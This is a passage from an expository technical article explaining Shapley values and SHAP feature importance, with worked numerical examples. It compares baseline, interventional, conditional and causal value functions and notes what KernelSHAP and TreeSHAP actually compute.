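# Shapley values and marginal-contribution feature importance: what they say about a model's reliance on its inputs, and when they can be computed efficiently

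## Marginal contributions and the Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups of players can achieve by acting together. It divides a group's payoff among its members according to how much each one adds by joining the others. In machine learning, the players are a model's inputs (columns of a table, words of a review, patches of an image), the payoff is the model's output, and each input's share of that output is its importance score. The best-known method of this kind is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is also the name of a family of software.

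A linear model hardly needs such a rule, since the effect of each input is its weight times its value. But when inputs interact, the amount one input adds depends on which others are present, so getting a single score means picking one of these amounts or combining several.

### Coalitions and marginal contributions

Let $N$ be the set of a model's $n$ inputs. A coalition $S$ is a subset of $N$ whose members count as present while all other inputs count as absent. A value function $v$ assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition, for example the output to expect from the model on the strength of the inputs in $S$ alone. There are several defensible ways to treat an absent input, and they can lead to quite different scores, but the arithmetic below is the same for all of them. When input $i$ joins a coalition $S$, its marginal contribution is

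$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

Suppose a model computes $10 \cdot A \cdot B + 4 \cdot C$, all three inputs equal 1, and an absent input counts as 0. The full coalition is then worth 14 and the pair $\{A,B\}$ is worth 10. Every other coalition is worth 4 if it contains $C$ and 0 if it does not. $C$ adds 4 to any coalition it joins. $A$ adds 10 if $B$ is already present and 0 otherwise, and the same holds with $A$ and $B$ swapped.

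The scores that take the least computation use a single marginal contribution per input. An input's solo value is what it adds to the empty coalition, which is 0, 0 and 4 for $A$, $B$ and $C$. Its leave-one-out value is what it adds to the coalition of all the others, or equivalently what the output loses when only that input is removed, which is 10, 10 and 4. Both kinds are common in practice. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) counts occlusion, feature ablation and permutation tests among the methods that remove one input at a time, and univariate predictors among those that include one at a time.

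The solo values sum to 4 instead of 14, because they leave out the joint effect of $A$ and $B$. The leave-one-out values sum to 24, because they count the same 10 twice, once for $A$ and once for $B$. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from text where solo values leave out a joint effect. A model classifies a film review containing the sentence "It is not heartwarming or entertaining" as negative. The word "not" has no sentiment of its own, so its solo value should be close to zero, even though it reverses the meaning of the words after it.

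With redundant inputs, by contrast, solo values overcount and leave-one-out values undercount. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, consider the expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so leave-one-out wrongly scores both as irrelevant. If an unknown value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability of a true result is 3/4 with neither value known and 1 with one or both known. Each value therefore has a solo value of 1/4, and their sum, 1/2, is twice the actual change of 1/4. Neither method is reliably the cautious choice, because which one overcounts depends on whether the inputs complement or duplicate each other, and a real model usually has some of both.

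### Averaging over joining orders

Let the inputs join one at a time, and credit each with its marginal contribution at the moment it joins. The credits now sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ without fail, because each step starts where the previous one ended. But they depend on the order. If $A$ joins before $B$, then $B$ collects the whole 10; if $B$ joins first, $A$ does. The Shapley value removes this arbitrariness by averaging over all $n!$ orders:

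$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. In the example there are six orders. $B$ precedes $A$ in three of them, so $A$ scores $(3 \cdot 10 + 3 \cdot 0)/6 = 5$. By the same count $B$ scores 5, and $C$, which adds 4 in every order, scores 4. The total is 14. Shapley himself, as Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

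Many orders lead to the same marginal contribution, and collecting them gives the form that most papers print:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w_{|S|} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right], \qquad w_s = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!},$$

where the sum runs over every coalition $S$ that leaves out $i$, and $w_s$ is the weight of a coalition of size $s$.

The two formulas agree because the weight on a coalition $S$ without $i$ is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. The members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining $n-|S|-1$ inputs in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways after it, so this fraction is $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$. For $A$ in the example, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for $\{B\}$ and $\{C\}$, and 1/3 for $\{B,C\}$. The corresponding marginal contributions are 0, 10, 0 and 10, so the weighted sum is again 5.

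Each very small or very large coalition gets more weight than a mid-sized one because there are fewer coalitions of those sizes. All coalitions of a given size together carry weight $1/n$, so the Shapley value averages marginal contributions first within each size and then across sizes, which is how Chen and colleagues write it. *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) uses this form to relate the Shapley value to simpler scores. The solo value is the average for coalitions of size 0, the leave-one-out value is the average for size $n-1$, and the Shapley value weights all sizes from 0 to $n-1$ equally. For $A$, the averages by size are 0, 5 and 10.

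The sum runs over $2^{n-1}$ coalitions. It is easy to compute for three inputs, but Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider exact evaluation generally infeasible beyond about twenty inputs.

### The axioms

The case for averaging over orders rests on a theorem that no other score satisfies four conditions most people find hard to object to. The conditions are easier to state if we shift $v$ so that $v(\emptyset) = 0$.

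Efficiency requires the scores to sum to $v(N)$, the number being explained. In the example, the scores 5, 5 and 4 sum to 14. Štrumbelj and Kononenko point out that this also normalises the scores, which makes them easier to compare across predictions and across models. Symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them, which is why $A$ and $B$ get the same score. The null player axiom gives a score of 0 to an input that adds nothing to any coalition.

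Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two value functions to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. If a model averages a hundred decision trees, one can score each tree and average the results. Linearity is the hardest of the four to defend in general. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* call symmetry and the treatment of dummies clearly desirable, but object that two games played together may induce behaviour unrelated to either one alone. The objection is weaker for models, because the sum is a sum of outputs. However, linearity limits what one can do with the scores afterwards. No simple conversion turns scores for a classifier's log-odds into scores for its probability, because probability is not a linear function of log-odds.

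(Readers who look up the original will find three axioms. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, Shapley's efficiency axiom applied to any coalition that contains every input of consequence, and so did the work of today's efficiency and null player axioms together.)

The uniqueness proof uses unanimity games. For a nonempty set $T$ of inputs, the unanimity game $u_T(S)$ equals 1 if $S$ contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. Inputs outside $T$ never add anything, so they score 0. Members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they score the same, and efficiency makes their scores sum to 1. The axioms therefore force each member's score to be $1/|T|$.

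Every value function $v$ can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. There are $2^n - 1$ unanimity games, one for each nonempty coalition, and the same number of values determine $v$, so it is enough to show that the games are linearly independent. Suppose a weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, were 0 on every coalition, and let $T_0$ be a smallest coalition with nonzero weight. Every other term is 0 on $T_0$, so the sum there equals the weight of $T_0$, which is a contradiction. By linearity, the scores for the unanimity games therefore determine the scores for $v$. The example is $10\,u_{\{A,B\}} + 4\,u_{\{C\}}$, so the scores of 5, 5 and 4 follow without listing any orders. The Shapley formula also satisfies the axioms. Efficiency holds in each joining order, and hence on average, and the other three axioms follow directly from the subset form.

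Štrumbelj and Kononenko derived the Shapley value by writing $v(S)$ as a sum of interactions, one for every subset of $S$, and splitting each interaction equally among the inputs involved. They split it equally because the interaction would not exist if any one of those inputs were missing. For "1 OR 1", the two single-input terms are 1/4 each, and the interaction is −1/4, which corrects for redundancy. Each input's Shapley value is therefore 1/4 minus half of 1/4, or 1/8.

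### What goes when efficiency goes

Solo and leave-one-out values satisfy symmetry, the null player axiom and linearity. So does the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value from the study of voting power, which gives every coalition the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

Efficiency is what separates the Shapley value from all of these, as *Explaining by Removing* notes. The example does not bring out the difference from the Banzhaf value, which is also 5, 5 and 4. An interaction among three inputs does. In the model $12 \cdot A \cdot B \cdot C$, with the same convention for absent inputs, each input has a nonzero marginal contribution to only one of four coalitions, so each Banzhaf value is 3. They sum to 9, and the other 3 units of output belong to nobody. Breaking a model into unanimity games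 shows how each score treats an interaction among $k$ inputs:

| Score | Share of a $k$-way interaction for each member | $A, B, C$ in $10AB + 4C$ | Each input in $12ABC$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | all of it if $k=1$, otherwise none | 0, 0, 4 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | all of it | 10, 10, 4 | 12 |
| Shapley | $1/k$ | 5, 5, 4 | 4 |
| Banzhaf | $1/2^{k-1}$ | 5, 5, 4 | 3 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf shares are equal for a two-way interaction, but for a ten-way interaction the ten Banzhaf shares add up to less than 2% of the effect. The Banzhaf total can also be too high. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) constructs a three-input game in which the full coalition is worth 0 but the Banzhaf values sum to 1/4.

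*Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) names 2-efficiency as the Banzhaf value's replacement for efficiency. Under 2-efficiency, if two inputs merge into one, the merged input scores the sum of their separate scores. In $12ABC$, $B$ and $C$ each have a Banzhaf value of 3, and merging them gives an input with a value of 6. Their Shapley values sum to 8 before the merger, but the merged input's Shapley value is 6. An analyst who is unsure whether day and month are one input or two might reasonably care more about 2-efficiency than about efficiency.

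How much efficiency matters depends on what the scores are for. Kwon and Zou argue that it is not essential for ranking inputs, because doubling every Shapley value breaks efficiency but preserves the order. This example shows only that ranking does not require the scores to have a particular total. Kwon and Zou also give up the equal weight on coalition sizes, which efficiency forces on any score of this family, and that can change the order. Switching to Banzhaf values can change it too. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* hypothesizes that Shapley and Banzhaf values order the inputs of tree ensembles identically, and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes the rankings as often similar in practice. For models in general, the two orders can differ. In the model $12ABC + 3.5D$, $D$ ranks below $A$ by Shapley value (3.5 against 4) but above it by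 Banzhaf value (3.5 against 3).

The Shapley value's efficiency also has a drawback, because a score that satisfies it need not equal the effect of removing the input. $A$ has a score of 5, but the output falls by 10 without it. Only the leave-one-out value measures the effect of removal. Naudot and colleagues show that when additional inputs can lower the value of a coalition, a Shapley value may not even have the same sign as that effect. It is therefore a mistake to read a SHAP chart as a list of how the output would change if each input were removed.

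### From game theory to machine learning

Game theory assumed that players could put a value on every prospect before them, and in *A value for n-person games*, Shapley (1953) wanted to include the prospect of having to play another game. Statisticians later used his value to divide importance among correlated variables in linear regression, retraining the model on every subset of variables. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to individual predictions by arbitrary classifiers. An earlier version of their method had also retrained the classifier for each subset, but the 2010 version instead averaged over substitute values for the absent inputs and estimated the scores by sampling.

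Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, aimed to support public accountability, for instance through a report accompanying a credit decision. They observed that inputs such as age and income may together have a large influence on a decision even when neither does alone. They used the Shapley value and other measures from the study of voting to average an input's marginal influence over many sets of inputs.

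The name SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing methods explain a prediction by a sum of the same form, a constant plus one term for each input present. These include LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the prediction, and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through a neural network. Building on a 1985 theorem by H. P. Young, Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley values give a sum of this form with three properties. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency. Missingness means that inputs absent from the original example get no credit. Consistency, which replaces linearity, means that if a model changes so that an input's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, the input's score must not fall.

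Symmetry, the remaining axiom in Young's theorem, is needed in this setting, although they also describe it as redundant. Crediting the inputs in the fixed order $A$, $B$, $C$ satisfies all three properties for every model, but in the running example it gives them 0, 10 and 4, even though $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. The uniqueness result holds once symmetry is included.

### Local and global scores

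The scores of 5, 5 and 4 are local, meaning that they explain only the prediction for $A = B = C = 1$. For an example with $A = 0$ and the other inputs at 1, the same model outputs 4, and the Shapley values are 0, 0 and 4. A global score describes a model or dataset as a whole. One way to get it is to average local scores over many examples, which can change the ranking. If all eight combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common, $A$ and $B$ each score 5 in a quarter of the cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1.25. $C$ averages 2, so it now ranks first instead of last.

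Another way is to change the value function. In SAGE (Shapley Additive Global ExplanationS), which Sarpong and Commey describe, $v(S)$ measures how well the model predicts the true outcomes across a dataset with only the inputs in $S$. The Shapley values then divide up the model's accuracy instead of one of its outputs. Datta and colleagues leave the choice open, so their "quantity of interest" can be the decision about one applicant, the rate of approval among women, or the gap in approval rates between two groups.

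The averaging formula is the same in all of these cases and the axioms apply equally to each, so the axioms don't help in choosing a value function. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) concludes from this that the uniqueness theorem gives little theoretical support to explanations of models, that efficiency is the only axiom that really matters for such explanations, and that no averaging method can correct a badly chosen $v$.

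## What it means for an input to be absent

Most models cannot run with an input missing. A credit model that takes income as an input needs some number in that field, so computing $v(S)$ for a coalition that leaves out some inputs requires choosing what to give the model in their place. The running example above used 0 for absent inputs. Changing this choice can move an input's score from zero to a tie for the highest.

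### Three value functions

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the example whose prediction we want to explain, and $X$ a random example from the data. For a set $S$ of inputs, let $x_S$ be their values in $x$, and let $\bar S$ be the set of inputs outside $S$.

The baseline value function takes the absent inputs from one fixed reference example $x'$:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

The interventional value function draws the absent inputs from the data, regardless of the values of the present ones, and averages the model's outputs:

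$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right].$$

The conditional value function also averages, but only over the values that the absent inputs take in examples that match $x$ on the present ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

Suppose the applicant is 19 and income is absent. The interventional version tries out incomes from the whole population, including those of senior surgeons, while the conditional version tries out only the incomes of 19-year-olds. (Many papers call interventional scores "marginal" or "off-manifold" and conditional ones "observational" or "on-manifold", the manifold being the region of input space where real data lie.)

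Since $v(N) = f(x)$ in all three cases, the sum of the scores depends on the value of the empty coalition. Baseline scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Interventional and conditional scores both sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, so they differ only in how they divide this total among the inputs.

The Shapley value is linear in $v$, so interventional scores are also the average of the baseline scores over reference examples drawn from the data. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses this fact to correct an earlier shortcut for neural networks, which used the average input as the only baseline. For a nonlinear model, the output at the average input generally differs from the average output.

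If the inputs are independent, the interventional and conditional value functions are the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right].$$

The first equality always holds. The second requires the inputs to be independent, so that the values in $S$ carry no information about the rest. For a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and independent inputs with means $\mu_i$, both scores equal $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. When the inputs are correlated, this formula still holds for the interventional score but not for the conditional score.

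"Interventional" can mean drawing the absent inputs from the data together or separately. Datta and colleagues drew each one separately, which also breaks the correlations among the absent inputs. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this choice changes the scores, using the model $x_1 x_2$ and data in which both inputs are 0 or both are 1, with equal chance. When both inputs are absent, drawing them together gives an average output of 0.5, and drawing them separately gives 0.25. The scores at (1,1) therefore sum to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. From here on, absent inputs are drawn together.

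### A copied input

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare conditional and interventional scores on an example small enough to work by hand. The model returns its first input and ignores its second: $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The prediction to explain is the output of 1 at (1,1). Adding a baseline of (0,0) for comparison gives:

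| Value function | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{X_1\})$ | $v(\{X_2\})$ | $v(\{X_1, X_2\})$ | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Baseline (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With two inputs, each score is the average of the solo value and the leave-one-out value. The conditional and interventional rows differ only in $v(\{X_2\})$. In the conditional row, $X_2 = 1$ implies $X_1 = 1$, so the expected output is 1 and $X_2$ has a solo value of 0.5. In the interventional row, we set $X_2$ to 1 and draw $X_1$ from the data, so the output is still 1 only half the time and $X_2$ has a solo value of 0.

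The conditional score therefore measures informational reliance, or how much knowing an input's value helps predict the output. Knowing $X_2$ helps exactly as much as knowing $X_1$, so they share the credit equally. The interventional score measures mechanical reliance, or how far the number in a given field moves the output from its average when the program runs. The baseline score also measures mechanical reliance, but relative to a single comparison case. With a baseline of (0,0), it divides the difference between the actual output of 1 and the output at (0,0) among the inputs. With a baseline of (1,1), the two outputs are the same, so both inputs score 0. Averaging the results for the two baselines gives 0.5 and 0, the interventional scores.

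### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is easy to compute with but hard to justify. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) consider a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs and an all-zeros baseline. If male is coded as 0, being male gets an attribution of 0 for a male subject. If male is coded as 1, and the model's coefficients are changed so that its predictions stay the same, being male gets −10. Using the mean as the baseline removes this discrepancy for linear models, but it compares the subject with someone half male and half female.

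Sundararajan and Najmi treat the choice of baseline as useful flexibility. A rejected loan applicant probably wants to know about things they can change, and a baseline that matches the applicant on age and other fixed characteristics gives those inputs a score of 0. They also prove a uniqueness theorem for baseline scores, using axioms about the model itself instead of about $v$. The axioms are linearity, symmetry, a zero score for inputs the model doesn't read, scores that don't depend on units of measurement, and a monotonicity condition: if the model's output never falls as an input rises, raising that input never lowers its score. The theorem takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't help with choosing one.

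One of their objections to averaging over the data is that it breaks symmetry. Let the model be $x_1 + x_2$, with independent inputs that are 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and otherwise 1. At (2,2), the inputs score $1-p$ and $1-q$, although the model treats them alike and their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues reply that the scores should differ, because the rarer value lies further from its mean and explains more of the departure from the average output. This seems right if the goal is to explain that departure, and a symmetry axiom that requires equal scores here fits a different goal.

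### Interventional against conditional scores

The argument for interventional scores starts from the premise that an explanation of a model is about a program. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true characteristics of a person from the numbers that enter the program. Whatever causes what in the outside world, the numbers cause the output. To find the effect of setting some of them, one sets them and leaves the rest as they were, which in Judea Pearl's notation for interventions gives

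$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right].$$

Here $Y$ is the program's output, and the right-hand side is the interventional value function. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function and proposed the interventional one as an approximation, assuming independent inputs. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional function is the correct definition and the conditional one is wrong, and they warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

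A second premise is that an input the model does not use should score 0. Conditional scores can violate this premise while satisfying the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to $v$ rather than $f$. In the copied-input example, $v_{\text{cond}}$ rises when $X_2$ joins the empty coalition, so $X_2$ is not a null player, even though $f$ ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression fitted to real data. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but conditional scores gave credit to the other seven as well. They point out that in a fairness audit, such a score could persuade people that a model is sensitive to an attribute it does not use.

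Both premises have critics. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, mention the opposing view that an input the model never reads should get credit when the model uses it through a proxy, as lenders did when they used neighbourhood in place of race. Their own objection is that interventional scores depend on the model's outputs for inputs unlike its training data. Suppose a dataset's column $X_3$ is always the product of $X_1$ and $X_2$. Computing $v_{\text{int}}(\{X_1, X_2\})$ means keeping $x_1$ and $x_2$ and drawing $X_3$ from other rows, so the model has to process combinations that break the rule. It saw none of these in training, so its outputs for them may have nothing to do with what it learned.

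*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) uses this to argue against reading reliance off the program at all. If the inputs obey a constraint, adding any multiple of that constraint to the model leaves every output on real data unchanged. In the copied-input example, the model $x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$ returns the same output as $x_1$ on all real data, because $x_1 - x_2$ is always 0 there. Its conditional scores at (1,1) are still 0.25 and 0.25, but its interventional scores are 5.5 and −5, although its output on real data is always 0 or 1.

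Frye and colleagues also tested the point on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. In the second, the global interventional score for sex was zero, while conditional scores explained both networks similarly. They describe the result as a hidden dependence, but the zero score may correctly reflect that the second network no longer responds to the sex field. An audit can check whether the network treats women worse by examining its outputs directly. It can also use the scores of all the inputs, not just the sensitive one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) trains a classifier to predict a person's protected group from the Shapley values behind the model's decision, and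 takes better-than-chance accuracy as proof of unequal treatment.

Interventional scores depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur, so anyone who controls the model's behaviour on those inputs can manipulate the scores.

Conditional scores have a different weakness, in that they depend on which inputs are listed. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding a redundant copy of an input. As a numerical example of their formulas, let $A$ and $B$ be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, let the model be $A \cdot B$, and explain its output at (1,1). The scores are 0.375 each. Now add $C$, a copy of $B$ that the model does not use. The conditional scores become 0.417 for $A$ and 0.167 each for $B$ and $C$. $A$ now scores higher than $B$, and its own score has changed, although the model is the same. The interventional scores stay at 0.375 for $A$ and $B$, with 0 for $C$. Two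 auditors who disagree about whether to list a proxy for a sensitive attribute could therefore get different conditional scores for the other inputs.

The same effect explains another of Sundararajan and Najmi's complaints, that conditional scores are not linear in the model. They score the model $y^2$ with $y$ as its only input and the model $x$ with $x$ as its only input, so $y$ scores 22.5 for the first and 0 for the second, but only about 13.25 for $y^2 + x$, which has both inputs. If both inputs are on the list throughout, $y$ scores about 11.25 for $y^2$ and 2 for $x$, and the scores add up because conditional expectations are linear in $f$.

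Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 and a reason to avoid Shapley explanations except in narrow settings. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) answer that each kind of score is meaningful for its own purpose, and illustrate this with two applications.

The first example is a logistic regression trained to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Setting each applicant's inputs to their means one after another, in order of score, lowered the predicted log-odds of default far more when the order followed the interventional ranking. This is a mathematical consequence of the definition, since the interventional score of an input to a linear model is exactly the change from setting that input to its mean.

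For the other application, Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of 1,000 genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one of a group of correlated inputs and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional score, because a gene that the lasso dropped could still get credit through genes correlated with it. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further tests. Yet interventional scores did about as well once the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours. So if the aim is to learn about the data, changing the model may be better than changing the value function.

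Frye and colleagues reject this division of labour. They argue that interventional scores are not even true to the model, because feeding it spliced examples is an uncontrolled way to study what it depends on. Their main demonstration uses an outlier detector and generated data with 20 inputs. Each input is a noisy reading of the same hidden bit, except that in outliers the first five are readings of the opposite bit. The detector classified every example correctly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five inputs the highest scores. Interventional explanations failed to do so in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often. Splicing caused the errors, because combining half of one example with half of another creates an outlier. The task is therefore about as unfavourable to interventional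 scores as any could be, but a fraud detector or a fault monitor would have the same problem.

These experiments don't show which score is better in general, because each one measures success in a way that favours one of the two. Janzing and colleagues also compared the scores on linear models, measuring error as the distance from $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the interventional score itself. In the lending test, success meant moving the model's output, and in the gene test it meant finding what generated the data. The outlier test counts an explanation as correct if it names the inputs that break the pattern in the data.

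The more accurate a model is, the less we can learn about the model itself from its conditional scores, and no choice of test removes this limitation. If a classifier's probabilities match the true ones, then $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the true probability of the outcome given the inputs in $S$, which doesn't depend on the model. Frye and colleagues present this as a strength and confirm it with survey data on drug use. The conditional scores of one random forest closely matched the scores they got by training a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten inputs and dividing the accuracy among the inputs. (Later sections return to value functions based on predictive power.) But two accurate models would get the same explanation even if they computed their outputs in quite different ways, so the scores don't help someone choose between them or debug one.

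Conditional scores are also harder to estimate. When inputs are continuous, averaging over the training examples that match $x$ may mean using only $x$ itself. Sundararajan and Najmi note that the first input to join then gets all the credit, so all inputs end up with equal scores, whatever the model. Avoiding this requires a second model of how the inputs depend on one another, which has its own errors. Frye and colleagues train a neural network for this, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tables. For some models, the interventional version also takes much less computation to calculate exactly.

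The interventional score is the better choice for asking what a program does with the numbers it receives, but how informative it is about real cases depends on how strongly the inputs constrain one another. When correlations are weak, most spliced examples are plausible and the two kinds of score will usually be close. When some inputs are near-copies of others or are computed from them, an interventional score can mostly reflect behaviour that nobody will ever observe. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) seeks a compromise by multiplying the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that implausible combinations count for little. This weakens the guarantee for inputs the model doesn't read, because an input is certain to score 0 only if neither the model nor the density depends on it.

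### Causal value functions

Suppose a loan model reads income but not education, and education raises income. How much does an applicant's education matter to the decision? The interventional score is 0, because the model has no use for the education field. The conditional score is positive, but it would also be positive if education had no effect on income and both merely reflected the wealth of the applicant's parents. A causal value function can tell these cases apart. It has the form

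$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right],$$

where the intervention now acts on the quantities in the world, and any inputs that they influence change in response. This takes a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to those it directly affects.

The formula looks like the one from Janzing and colleagues, and the shared word "intervention" causes much confusion. Their intervention changes numbers inside the computer and leaves all other inputs alone. Chen, Covert and colleagues explain that this amounts to assuming a causal graph with no arrows between inputs, so they prefer the name "marginal".

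In the copied-input example, the causal scores depend on why the inputs agree. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, setting $X_2$ to 1 also sets $X_1$ to 1, so the output is 1 and the scores are 0.25 each, the same as the conditional ones. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, or something else causes both, setting $X_2$ has no effect on $X_1$, so the scores are 0.5 and 0, the same as the interventional ones. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes the general pattern for two inputs, in which the causal scores equal the interventional ones if a hidden common cause produces the correlation, and the conditional ones if the inputs influence each other in a cycle.

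Causal reasoning also gives an argument against conditional scores. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that conditioning carries information from effects back to their causes. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, learning $X_2$ changes what we expect of $X_1$, so $X_2$ gets credit for its cause's influence. This is acceptable when the scores are meant to measure information, but misleading when they are used to advise people on what to change.

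Researchers disagree about how to divide credit between a cause and its effect. When $X_2$ causes $X_1$, one could argue that $X_2$ deserves all 0.5, since $X_1$ only passes on the influence of $X_2$. Asymmetric Shapley values give this result by averaging only over the orders in which causes join before their effects, which violates the symmetry axiom. Kumar and colleagues consider it a serious limitation that the scores then depend on prior causal knowledge. Sun and colleagues object that under such orders a cause can never get credit for what it achieves in combination with its effects, and they assign credit to the arrows of the graph instead of to the inputs. All these methods need a causal graph, which the data alone can seldom establish, and the scores will be wrong if the graph is.

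### What the software computes

Lundberg and Lee's paper uses the conditional definition, but their software usually calculates something else. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator, draws absent inputs from a background dataset without regard to the present ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore list it as a method that was proposed with the conditional value function but estimates the interventional one. When given a single reference example, KernelSHAP produces baseline scores.

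TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees and their ensembles, has two settings. The interventional setting uses a background dataset, as KernelSHAP does. The path-dependent setting uses the proportion of training examples that went down each branch. Kumar and colleagues class the path-dependent setting as conditional, but note that it cannot give credit to an input the trees never use. In the copied-input example, it would therefore give $X_2$ a score of 0, where the true conditional score is 0.25. Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's scores on the drug-use data roughly followed the interventional ones, so it is risky to treat them as conditional. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) describes both KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP as typically computing interventional scores.

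The literature has not settled on a default either. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional formulation standard. In the same year, Sarpong and Commey recommended using interventional TreeSHAP for tabular data and also discussing conditional scores when the correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another.

Under their reporting checklist, authors should name the value function and state the baseline or reference distribution, including how many reference examples they drew. They should also state what counts as an input, which matters most for conditional scores because adding one redundant column can change all of them.

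## Importance as the largest marginal contribution

When $v(S)$ measures how well the inputs in $S$ predict the true outcomes across a dataset, as in SAGE, the scores can describe either the model or the data, depending on whether one retrains the model for each coalition. Scientists who want to learn about the data have reason to doubt that they should average marginal contributions.

### Value functions based on predictive power

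Let $Y$ be the outcome and $\ell$ a loss function, which penalises wrong predictions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define two measures of what a coalition is worth. Universal predictive power is the drop in the smallest achievable expected loss when a predictor may use the inputs in $S$:

$$v(S) = \min_{c} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(c, Y)\right] - \min_{g} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(g(X_S), Y)\right],$$

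where $c$ is a constant prediction and $g$ can be any function of the inputs in $S$. Estimating it means training a new model on every coalition. No particular model appears in the formula, so the scores describe the data.

Model-based predictive power keeps one trained model $f$ and restricts it:

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\emptyset, Y)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\right], \qquad f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

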